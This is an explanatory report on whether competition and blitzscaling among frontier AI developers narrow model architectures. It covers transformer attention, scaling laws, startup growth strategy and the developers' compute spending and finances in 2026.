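# Blitzscaling and competitive races among AI developers: effects on architecture choice, research diversity and safety

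## AI developers, model architectures and what is at issue

Blitzscaling is a business strategy of growing by prioritizing speed over efficiency before anyone knows whether doing so will work. According to one argument that starts from this idea, competition pushes companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) to move fast, and moving fast has narrowed the kinds of AI they build, which has harmed research and safety. Whether this argument is right depends partly on how the technology works and how similar the companies' models are.

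### The frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. The closest thing to an overall ranking is the Intelligence Index, in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine sets of tasks covering coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them.

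Meta and several Chinese companies follow at some distance. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched the index in October, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 against the leader's 58, but Moonshot had not yet released it. The best model that anyone could already download scored 32. Outsiders can inspect the design of a published model, but the public knows little about how developers build the most advanced ones, so most of the evidence about architecture comes from models that trail the leaders.

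The frontier also moves, so a company that stops improving its models falls behind it. Legislators need a fixed threshold, and as Rijo explained in *Explaining frontier model* (2026), they have based it on compute, at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in European Union law and 10²⁶ in California and New York.

### How developers make a model

Compute means computing power, and the word can refer to either the specialised chips or the number of calculations they carry out. Developers use most of their compute for deep learning, a method in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The program is a neural network, which consists of layers of connected simple units. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight or parameter. When the network gets an example wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

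The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes development as a series of overlapping stages. Developers collect and clean data, then pretrain the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, across a very large body of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

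Kaplan and colleagues also estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters, all active at every step, on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. That is a little under the European threshold, and doubling the number of parameters would put the model over it.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly. Developers then refine it, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human judgements or from automatic checks on tasks with verifiable answers, as in mathematics and programming. Finally, the developer adds filters, tools and an interface and deploys the system, either to the public or only to its own staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system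 from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It adds that recent gains have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and longer pretraining. Two developers can therefore use much the same design but train it quite differently.

### The transformer and full attention

A model's architecture is the plan of its computation, as distinct from its size, data and training. The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer for machine translation, and nearly all leading language models now use a version of it. Most earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they processed text one token at a time and carried forward a summary of what had come before. The transformer connects all positions in the text directly, so chips can process them in parallel.

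The operation that makes the connections is attention. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one token by the key of another to get a score for how much the second bears on the first. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and with these weights it averages the values. In "The crew left the ship because it was sinking", a well-trained model might put a heavy weight on "ship" and a light one on "crew" when it processes "sinking". Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, write the whole operation as

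softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax is the step that turns scores into weights. The product QKᵀ is a table with one row and one column for every token. Full attention fills in this table for the whole text.

In full attention, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens gives a table of one million comparisons, and a text of 2,000 tokens gives four million. Language models leave out the half of the table that pairs each token with later ones, but doubling the text still quadruples the comparisons. The context window, the longest text that a model can take in at once, is now very large. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model's window as one million tokens. Full attention over a text that long would need a trillion comparisons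 in each layer.

Doubling the length of a text quadruples only part of the transformer's computation. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) splits the computation for attention into a part that grows with the square of the text's length and a part that grows in proportion to it, and the rest of the transformer adds more of the proportional kind. By the operation counts of Kaplan and colleagues, the comparisons between tokens, which are the quadratic part, take n/12d times as much computation as everything else, where n is the number of tokens and d is now the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. With a width of 10,000 and a text of 1,000 tokens, the comparisons add less than one per cent, and doubling the text roughly doubles the total. At 120,000 tokens they take as much computation as everything else together. At a million they take more than eight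 times as much, and doubling the text from there multiplies the total by about 3.8.

The quadratic term added little computation in the transformer's first years. *Attention Is All You Need* dealt with single sentences, usually shorter than the model's width, and suggested in passing that each token in a very long text could attend only to nearby tokens. Kaplan and colleagues worked with texts of 1,024 tokens and left the term out of their estimates. Long documents, and agents that accumulate long records of their own work, made the term a serious computational burden. This gave developers a reason to try efficient attention, a family of replacements for standard attention that skip or compress most of the comparisons between tokens.

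### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its compute. Loss measures error in prediction: it is low when the model gave a high probability to the tokens that actually came next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C⁻ᵅ

where C is the compute (or the size, or the data), L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never crosses, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the returns come in. For language models they come in slowly. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their laws without a floor, found that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Their exponent for compute, 0.050, implies that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Anyone who wants a large improvement from scale alone has to multiply the budget, not just add to it.

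Kaplan and colleagues also varied the shape of their networks at a fixed size, and a network of 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This result compares transformers of different proportions, so it does not show that architecture is unimportant. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers usually fit a scaling law while holding the architecture fixed, and that both the form of the law and its coefficients may depend on which architecture they chose. A smooth curve for transformers is good evidence that a bigger transformer will have a lower loss, but researchers would have to fit a second curve to learn whether another architecture would have done better with the same compute.

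### Three meanings of "a single architecture"

People who complain that AI developers have all settled on a single architecture may mean full attention, which is one operation inside the model. They may instead mean the large language model recipe, a transformer pretrained on text and then trained by reinforcement learning, or deep learning as a whole. Strictly speaking, only the first is a claim about architecture, because the recipe includes a training method and deep learning covers many architectures. But people use "architecture" for all three, and the facts about each differ a lot.

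Developers whose designs are public increasingly differ in how much they use full attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 model releases from 14 families and classifies the 58 that disclosed enough detail. It counts a model as a hybrid if it combines different kinds of attention or memory. None of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 in 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 in 2026, up to late September. Kimi K3 has three layers of linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, for every layer that keeps the tokens separately accessible. MiniMax-M3 uses full attention in 3 of its 60 layers and sparse attention in the other 57, while K2-Horizon has kept full attention throughout. MiniMax began with a hybrid, went back to full attention, and then moved away from it again.

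Tan and colleagues picked their releases by hand and did not weight them by use, so the counts show what developers have designed but are little guide to which designs people mostly run. A larger gap is that the counts leave out the three leaders' closed models. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, find the same shift among open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma 4, which both combine full attention with layers that compare each token only with nearby ones. These open models offer some hints about the closed ones, but a company may build its flagship differently from the model it gives away.

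Performance is a weaker reason for developers to avoid hybrids than it was until recently. In October 2025, Fichtl and colleagues found that no model in the top ten of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, was known to depart from full attention. By May 2026, open hybrids had reached the top five of Chatbot Arena's web-development ranking and the top twenty of its text ranking.

The variety has limits, however. Tan and colleagues separately examined eleven of the strongest open-weight models and found that all of them keep some way of retrieving individual earlier tokens, which attention can do but a pure running summary cannot. Developers have changed the amount and kind of attention in these models, but none has removed it.

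Developers' models are much more uniform at the level of the recipe. Most leading general-purpose models are transformers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a hybrid keeps the transformer's general plan even where the operation inside has changed. The survey by Tan and colleagues is not evidence on this point, because it included only models that generate text token by token. Variety in the recipe is easier to find outside language. The same report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI, and Google's developers built it alongside their language models. One company can thus follow several recipes within deep learning. In late 2026, developers' architectures can accurately be described as diversifying or as nearly all the same, depending on the level at which they are compared.

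### The argument in four links

With those distinctions in hand, the argument about competition and sameness comes apart into four claims:

1. AI developers blitzscale.
2. Racing, or competition in which the reward depends on finishing ahead of rivals, speeds them up.
3. Speed ties them to one architecture.
4. The resulting sameness harms research and safety.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. For example, blitzscaling means putting speed ahead of efficiency under uncertainty, so developers could spend vast sums quickly without blitzscaling if they had a good enough idea of what the money would buy. Scaling laws let them forecast a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, but that is not enough to forecast revenue.

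Competing companies also do not always move fast. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) had no doubt that AI companies were racing. But he compared the frontier in August 2026 to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and nobody overtakes, even though no formal agreement required the companies to do so.

The third link looks weak if "architecture" means full attention, because developers moved away from it in the years when they were supposed to be racing hardest. The link looks stronger if "architecture" means the recipe, but the fact that developers share a recipe does not establish that speed is the cause, since unhurried developers might have chosen the same one on its merits. On the last link, a common design could conceivably help safety if what researchers learn about one company's model carries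 over to the others.

A chain of claims like this is less likely to hold than it seems. A reader who gives the first claim an 80% chance of being true, and each later claim an 80% chance if the ones before it are true, should give all four together only about 40%. But racing could still be harmful even if one of the claims is false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk. That concern is about haste itself, and it would be just as serious if every developer used a different architecture.

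The third and fourth claims also have to be about the same thing. Racing might keep developers on the language-model recipe, and full attention might have a weakness shared by every model that uses it. Both could be true without supporting the argument, because a developer can keep the recipe and replace most of the full attention.

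## What blitzscaling is and when it pays

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Chris Yeh, an entrepreneur and writer, taught a class on blitzscaling at Stanford University before they described the strategy in their book *Blitzscaling* (2018). Their definition refers to uncertainty about the business itself. Founders spend money and hire staff before they fully understand their market or business model, as Hoffman explained at a talk covered in Hackford's article *Blitzscaling* (2019).

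The payments company PayPal, where Hoffman was an executive, is an early case. In 2000 it was growing by 5% a day, enough to double its customers in about two weeks. It let people pay by credit card for free and absorbed the card companies' 3% charge on every transaction, but had not worked out who would eventually cover the cost. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly retells the story in *The fundamental problem with Silicon Valley's favorite growth strategy* (2019). PayPal later charged businesses for the service and moved most customers to cheaper bank transfers, and eBay bought it for $1.5 billion.

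### Four kinds of growth

Hoffman and Yeh distinguish blitzscaling from other kinds of rapid growth. Their article *The Blitzscaling Basics* (2019), adapted from the book, sorts growth by whether a company puts speed or efficiency first and by whether it already knows what its spending will bring.

| | Outcome uncertain | Outcome well understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency first** | Classic startup growth | Classic scaleup growth |
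| **Speed first** | Blitzscaling | Fastscaling |

In classic startup growth, a young company spends carefully while it looks for a product that meets strong demand (product–market fit). In classic scaleup growth, an established company funds only projects whose expected return exceeds the cost of capital. Fastscaling and blitzscaling both give up efficiency for speed, but only a fastscaling company knows roughly what it will give up and gain.

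Suppose a company knows each new customer will bring in $80, and it can win customers slowly for $40 each or quickly for $60 each. Paying $60 is fastscaling, because the company spends an extra $20 per customer for speed and knows it will still make $20 on each. If a customer might bring in only $20, paying $60 is blitzscaling. An outsider who sees only the growth and the spending cannot tell which the company is doing.

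Investors and banks readily finance fastscaling because they can model the return. A blitzscaling company asks them to gamble, and it usually needs more money because it has to keep some in reserve to cover its mistakes.

In *Blitzscaling*, Hoffman and Yeh expect a company to go through startup growth until it finds product–market fit, then blitzscaling, then fastscaling, and finally scaleup growth once it leads its industry. They apply the same cycle to individual products, so a large and profitable company can blitzscale a new one. Their example is the Chinese company Tencent, which had more than ten thousand employees and a messaging service with 650 million users when it began work on WeChat in 2010. The new app threatened both the old service and Tencent's income from mobile carriers. Tencent's chief executive approved it the night he received the proposal, a team of ten built it in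 two months, and it had 100 million users sixteen months after the proposal.

### First-scaler advantage

Hoffman and Yeh think the waste can be worth it because of first-scaler advantage, the lasting benefits they say go to the first company to reach large scale. Some of these benefits come from network effects, in which each additional user makes a product more valuable to the others. A new host on the room-rental site Airbnb gives guests slightly more choice, and more guests attract more hosts. A rival with few hosts and guests will struggle to attract more of either.

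Size also attracts money and staff. Investors become more confident in a company as it expands, so they give it more capital, which it spends on expanding further. Skilled people want to join a company that is clearly succeeding because they can still get shares in it at much less risk than at a new startup. They improve the product, which helps the company grow further.

Hoffman and Yeh offer thin evidence that being first to scale attracts talent. They compare Twitter, whose market value peaked at nearly $37 billion, with Tumblr, which sold itself to Yahoo for about $1 billion. Twitter could hire an experienced executive from Google, while Tumblr, in New York, could not easily find people who had managed rapid growth. This suggests that access to talent helps a company scale, but it is much weaker evidence that being first to scale brings the talent.

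Very fast growth may also make a company a worse place to work. *Firm Growth and the Job Satisfaction of the Startup Workforce* (Bort, Wiklund and Yu, 2025) covers 7,962 employees at 263 startups. Job satisfaction was higher where the workforce grew at a moderate rate than where it grew slowly or very quickly. Rapid sales growth was indirectly linked to lower satisfaction, through problems with managers' performance.

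The first company to scale need not be the first to enter the market. The workplace messaging company Slack spent nearly five years on its product before launch, raising $17 million in that time, and then raised another $163 million within eight months. O'Reilly gives the example of GNN, the first web portal, which his company launched in 1993. He did not want to give up control in return for the capital that rapid growth would need, and he sold GNN to AOL in 1995. Yahoo started a year after GNN, took venture capital and became the leading portal. Yahoo's rise fits first-scaler advantage well, but Google later displaced it, which is a reason to doubt how long the advantage lasts.

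Hoffman and Yeh recommend blitzscaling for both attack and defence. An attacker can take a market before established companies respond, as they say Slack did with Microsoft and Salesforce. A defender can set a pace that keeps its rivals busy catching up. Their main defensive case is Airbnb, which had 40 employees and had raised $7 million when a German imitator, Wimdu, appeared in March 2011. Within weeks Wimdu had 400 employees, 20 offices and $90 million in funding. Its backers offered to sell it for a 25% stake in Airbnb. Airbnb refused and raised $112 million. By the following spring it had nine international offices and ten times the bookings it had in early 2011. Hoffman has a stake in this account, since his firm had invested in Airbnb and he advised it to fight. But Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, also said that Wimdu's backers "forced us to scale faster than we ever would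 have."

### Two firms and one prize

Chesky meant that as thanks, but two companies that force each other to go faster can both end up worse off. According to Hoffman and Yeh, blitzscaling becomes rational when the prize is big enough and the competition for it is intense enough. A small example shows how big the prize and how intense the competition must be.

Two firms compete for a prize worth 100. Growing slowly costs a firm 10 and growing fast costs it 30. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it wins nine times in ten. A firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by the prize, minus its cost:

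| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm goes slow** | 50 − 10 = 40 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| **Firm goes fast** | 90 − 30 = 60 | 50 − 30 = 20 |

Going fast is the dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. A firm that goes fast expects 60 instead of 40 if its rival goes slow, and 20 instead of 0 if its rival goes fast. So both firms go fast and each expects 20, although each would have expected 40 if both had gone slow. Together they spend an extra 40 without changing either firm's chances.

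With a prize of 40, the result reverses, and a firm does better by going slow whatever its rival does. If the rival goes slow, the firm expects 10 from going slow and 6 (36 − 30) from speeding up. If the rival speeds up, the firm expects to lose 6 by going slow and 10 by speeding up.

In this example, speed adds 40 percentage points to a firm's chance of winning, whatever the rival does, and costs an extra 20. It therefore pays only if 40% of the prize is more than 20, which means a prize above 50. If a fast firm facing a slow rival won only 60% of the time, speed would add just 10 points, and the prize would have to exceed 200. Whether speed pays therefore depends as much on the strength of first-scaler advantage as on the size of the market. A firm with no rival gets the prize at either speed, so it saves 20 by going slow. Hoffman gave similar advice in an interview, *Hey Reid Hoffman,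 What Is Blitzscaling?* (Marinova, 2018), saying that a company with no competition and no need for critical mass should watch its costs and fastscale at most.

Strictly speaking, the firms in this example are fastscaling, because they know the odds and the costs. They would face uncertainty if the prize were equally likely to be 100 or 40. The average prize would then be 70, which is above 50, so the chance of a large prize would be enough to make both firms go fast. On average, each would make 20 if the prize turned out to be 100 and lose 10 if it turned out to be 40. Before knowing the size of the prize, each would expect to make 5, compared with 25 if both went slow.

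In the example, speed affects who gets the prize but not how much it is worth. If fast growth makes the market larger or creates it sooner, two fast firms may do better than two slow ones. The example also leaves out customers, who may gain from subsidised prices, and outsiders, who may be exposed to dangers. Some models of AI races include those dangers.

### How Amazon and Oracle handled the risk

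Hoffman and Yeh advise a company to be selective about the risks it takes for speed, and to tie them to a small number of hypotheses about how the business will develop so that it can see which hypotheses are failing. Amazon did something similar. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote in the letter to shareholders for 1997 that the company was putting growth first because it believed its business model depended on scale. He also promised to measure each programme and drop those that did not earn an acceptable return.

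Hoffman and Yeh use Amazon from 1996 to 1999 as their prime example, but they overstate its growth. They give its 1996 revenue as $5.1 million and calculate a 322-fold increase. Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2000), its annual report to the American financial regulator, puts sales at $15.7 million in 1996 and $1.64 billion in 1999, a roughly 104-fold increase. The workforce grew nearly fiftyfold, to 7,600.

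Blitzscaling involves what Hoffman and Yeh call inefficiency under uncertainty, so Amazon's losses are better evidence of it than its growth is. Amazon lost about 40 cents for every dollar of sales in 1996 and about 20 cents in 1998. In 1999 it opened eight distribution centres and, between July and November, began selling toys, electronics, software, video games and home-improvement goods. Its loss that year rose to 44 cents per dollar of sales, or $720 million in all, $215 million of which was an accounting charge, mostly from acquisitions. Amazon had put stock in the wrong warehouses, so it had to send some orders in several parcels, and it took about $39 million in inventory charges. It also told investors that its business model was unpredictable and that it could not accurately forecast its revenue.

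The database company Oracle is their example of how blitzscaling can go wrong. An early employee said at the Computer History Museum's *RDBMS Workshop* (2007) that Oracle doubled in size in ten of its first eleven years. Former staff at the workshop said it kept this up by paying salespeople huge sums for beating their targets, and that some salespeople secured sales by agreeing side letters with customers, outside the official contract. Meanwhile, Oracle had rewritten the core of its database for version 6, which proved unstable. Some customers could not use what Oracle delivered and refused to pay for it.

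Oracle's managers had no time to learn their jobs. An executive quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Oracle Conquers Woes, Returns to Profitability* (1993) said that people went from managing 10 staff to 50 and then 200 in successive years. The company also counted sales before it had delivered the product or received the money. It made its first loss in the 1991 financial year and, in one analyst's words, "just about ran out of money". Tech Monitor's *Despite falling sales in last quarter Oracle feels much happier about itself* reported that it was in long negotiations with its banks. Tech Monitor also reported that Oracle later paid $24 million to settle shareholders' lawsuits and a $100,000 fine to settle the regulator's charges that it had inflated its revenue, without admitting or denying those charges.

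Oracle lost $12.4 million that year on sales of just over $1 billion, or about one cent per dollar of sales. Amazon lost 44 cents per dollar but was in less immediate danger, because it had borrowed heavily and ended 1999 with about $700 million in cash and securities. Oracle was waiting for customers to pay for software that did not work. Its rule that sales must double every year was also a poor guide, because meeting it did not show whether the product was any good, especially when staff could meet it on paper.

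Oracle recovered after its founder, Larry Ellison, brought in more experienced managers. According to an executive who was there, its revenue rose from $1.5 billion in 1993 to $6 billion in 1997, or about 41% a year. So it could still grow quickly after it stopped trying to double. It was also lucky that two fast-growing rivals, Sybase and Informix, made serious mistakes of their own soon afterwards.

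### O'Reilly's objection

Part of O'Reilly's objection is that Amazon and Oracle are both survivors. He calls blitzscaling "survivorship bias masquerading as a strategy", because for every PayPal there were hundreds or thousands of internet companies that spent heavily and never found a way to make money. Suppose that 1,000 startups grow recklessly and 10 become giants, while 100 grow carefully and 2 become giants. Ten of the twelve giants were reckless, so a book about giants would make recklessness look like the secret of success, even though the careful startups were twice as likely to become giants.

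O'Reilly also denies that most of the famous giants blitzscaled. Google raised only $36 million before going public, and it was already very profitable by then. Facebook raised far more, $2.3 billion, but ran close to break-even from fairly early on. In his view, these companies grew fast because their products were good, and Hoffman and Yeh have mistaken the result for the cause. Amazon fits his account less well, and O'Reilly allows that it is arguably an exception. He says it had positive cash flow long before its public offering, but it went public in May 1997, less than two years after opening for business in July 1995.

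O'Reilly is just as worried that investors choose the winners before customers can. In 2012 Sidecar launched a service that let ordinary drivers sell rides in their own cars. Lyft copied the idea about three months later, and Uber followed. By 2015 Sidecar had closed, having raised $35.5 million against Lyft's $2 billion and Uber's $7.3 billion. With that much money, Uber and Lyft could sell rides below cost, so passengers never had to choose among the three companies at prices that covered the cost of the service. Passengers might still have preferred Uber or Lyft at those prices, and investors may have backed Uber partly because it was already doing better. O'Reilly concedes that nobody will ever know how the market would have developed without the money.

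Hoffman's test for whether blitzscaling is working partly confirms this worry. He told Marinova that the simplest measure is whether a company can raise capital or bring in revenue to fund its growth, since investors are usually smart and careful. But if investors judge a company by its growth, and the company buys that growth with investors' money, the test is circular. Hoffman has warned founders about "fake" growth of this kind, and also looks at whether customers stay and whether each sale will eventually make money. Even so, he admitted that a company can't fully know whether the strategy has worked until it is close to the end.

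His other caveats answer more of the objection. In *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup* (2019), a discussion summary published by his investment firm, Greylock, he says that a company should blitzscale only if it faces or expects competition, can raise a lot of capital early, and has enough product–market fit. He also tells companies not to take systemic risks, by which he means risks of seriously harming individuals or breaking something society relies on, such as a payment system. O'Reilly accepts that the book sets sensible conditions, including a very large market, a lasting advantage from size and high profit margins on each sale, and even agrees that Airbnb was right to blitzscale.

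Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how often those conditions hold. Both have money at stake, because Hoffman invests in companies that grow fast and O'Reilly's venture firm runs a fund for companies that support themselves with their own revenue. In 2024, O'Reilly extended his criticism to AI companies.

### Evidence on early scaling

Data on failed as well as successful startups can reduce survivorship bias. *When do startups scale* (Lee and Kim, 2024) looked at the trade-off between waiting to scale, which risks losing an idea to imitators, and scaling early, which risks committing to an idea that does not work.

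Companies do not announce when they begin to scale, so Lee and Kim dated the start from when each startup first advertised for a manager or a salesperson. They had 6.3 million job postings from more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Ready to scale your startup* (2024). Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where both researchers work, reports that startups that scaled within six to twelve months of their founding were 20 to 40% more likely to fail. If 30 in 100 other startups failed, that would mean 36 to 42 in 100 of the early scalers. Lee and Kim found no sign that the early scalers made up for this with more successful company sales or public offerings.

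The association with failure was especially strong for platform companies, which connect groups of users such as drivers and passengers. This is a problem for Hoffman and Yeh's argument, because network effects should make platforms the best candidates for blitzscaling. However, startups that entered a market with no competitors tended to scale later, which is consistent with Hoffman's advice and the two-firm example.

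Lee and Kim did not assign startups to scale early or late, so some of the difference may reflect which founders choose to scale early. A startup with a weak product, for example, might hire salespeople early because the product sells poorly without them. Lee and Kim favor the explanation that early scalers learn too little before they scale, and early scalers did run fewer A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. But Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, found that young ventures that ran such tests failed faster, while older firms that ran them were more likely to scale. Testing may help some founders give up on a bad idea sooner, in which case a quick failure is not always a bad result.

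The measure also differs from blitzscaling, because a first sales job marks when a startup began to scale, not how fast it then grew or how much it wasted. The average startup in the study began to scale after about four years. Lee's example of patience is the online pharmacy PillPack, which started in 2013, experimented for several years, hired heavily from 2016 and sold itself to Amazon in 2018. Hoffman and Yeh recommend a similar order. The study is therefore good evidence against scaling in the first year, but much weaker evidence about blitzscaling after a company has found a product people want. However, Hoffman asks only for "enough" product–market fit and says that companies may still be working out their business plan when they launch.

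Blitzscaling can be worthwhile even if it makes failure more likely, as Hoffman and Yeh say it does. A 1% chance of building a company worth $10 billion is worth $100 million on average, while a 10% chance of building one worth $500 million is worth $50 million. The second strategy produces ten times as many successful exits, but an investor with shares in a hundred startups can reasonably prefer the first. A founder or an employee has only one startup, and the first strategy gives them a 99% chance of ending up with nothing.

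## Whether AI developers are blitzscaling

AI developers are blitzscaling only if they put speed of growth ahead of efficiency while the outcome is uncertain. First-scaler advantage is a reason to blitzscale, not part of the definition, so a developer could make the expensive mistake of blitzscaling in a market where the first company to scale gains nothing lasting.

### Speed over efficiency

Five companies planned to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, up to $88 billion. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on such equipment than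 their operations generated in cash.

They have committed even more for later years. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of that total across Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of it, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Future leases make up $1.3 trillion of the total, and some run for 30 years.

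Neither total measures what frontier developers spend. Bloomberg's count includes some deals unrelated to data centres, and much of the world's AI hardware is used for other purposes. The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses a large part of its compute to choose which posts and adverts people see. Adding the developers' commitments to the cloud companies' would also count some data centres twice because, for example, Amazon pays to build a data centre and Anthropic then pays to rent it.

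Large spending is not in itself inefficient, either. A company that buys $200 billion of equipment at a good price and has enough paying customers to use it fully is being efficient. Evidence that a developer puts speed first has to show that it paid extra to go faster.

Anthropic's accounts, which it published in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares on the stock market, contain evidence of this kind. In the first half of 2025, it had an operating loss of $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion, or about $1.80 for every dollar of sales, four times Amazon's rate of loss in 1999. In the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), its revenue was $16.3 billion and its operating loss was $693 million, or about four cents per dollar. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the increased value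 of notes it had issued to investors. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute at the end of 2025, and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic then went back to paying extra to grow faster. It spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. The $9.9 billion total included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost notably more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Earlier in the year, Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for itself, and part of a second data centre. Epoch AI suspects that the price includes a large premium.

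OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at more than $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year before. Revenue was lower in the first months of the year, so OpenAI will probably spend more on compute alone than it earns in 2026.

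### What the developers can predict

Scaling laws are the main reason to think that AI developers might be fastscaling rather than blitzscaling. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes compute scaling as the key to AI progress. But a predictable fall in a model's loss leads to a profit only if the model gets better at tasks customers care about, customers pay for the improvement, and rivals don't offer the same thing for less, and scaling laws don't predict any of these.

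AI developers' forecasts of their own revenue have missed in both directions. Anthropic reached its end-of-2026 target of $30 billion in annualised revenue eight months early, while OpenAI missed internal targets for revenue and users, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, privately questioned whether the company could pay for future compute if revenue did not grow faster. When the investor Brad Gerstner asked about revenue projections, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered to help find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. Anthropic's underestimate and OpenAI's shortfall are equally good evidence that the companies did not know what their spending would bring, whereas a fastscaling company would have known.

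Long contracts make these errors dangerous. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $81 billion and purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute. It expected to incur $451.6 billion of those commitments by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, it would take in about $340 billion over that period, which is over $110 billion less than it would owe on those commitments, even before paying salaries. If its revenue grew by 50% a year, it would take in about $880 billion, and the commitments would use up about half.

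Although Anthropic grew about fourteenfold in a year, it is hard to forecast whether it will grow by 50%, because no company has grown from $1 billion to $81 billion this quickly. Anthropic also cannot wait to see how much it grows before making commitments. Tully reports that its contracts came to $630 billion when it first filed, and that it could not cancel about 70% of them by value.

Anthropic does have the reserve that Hoffman and Yeh recommend. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. That would cover the shortfall in the example, so the company could survive a wrong guess of that size, but it would not also cover several years of salaries and other costs.

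The cloud companies face less uncertainty because, if one developer fails, Amazon or Google can rent the same chips to another or use them in its older businesses. They would be in trouble only if overall demand for AI fell short of expectations. Investors take that possibility seriously. Worries about AI spending, along with a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel, contributed to a loss of more than $1 trillion in the value of Nasdaq 100 companies on 30 October.

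### Whether the first to scale keeps its lead

Compute is the most plausible source of first-scaler advantage in AI. Revenue pays for compute, which developers use to build better models that bring in more revenue. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that the company's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The world's stock of AI compute was growing about threefold a year. Epoch AI calculates that if two leading developers began with a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs each year, they would double their share in two and a half years. Latecomers would have to bid for the rest, and the price of renting AI chips had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

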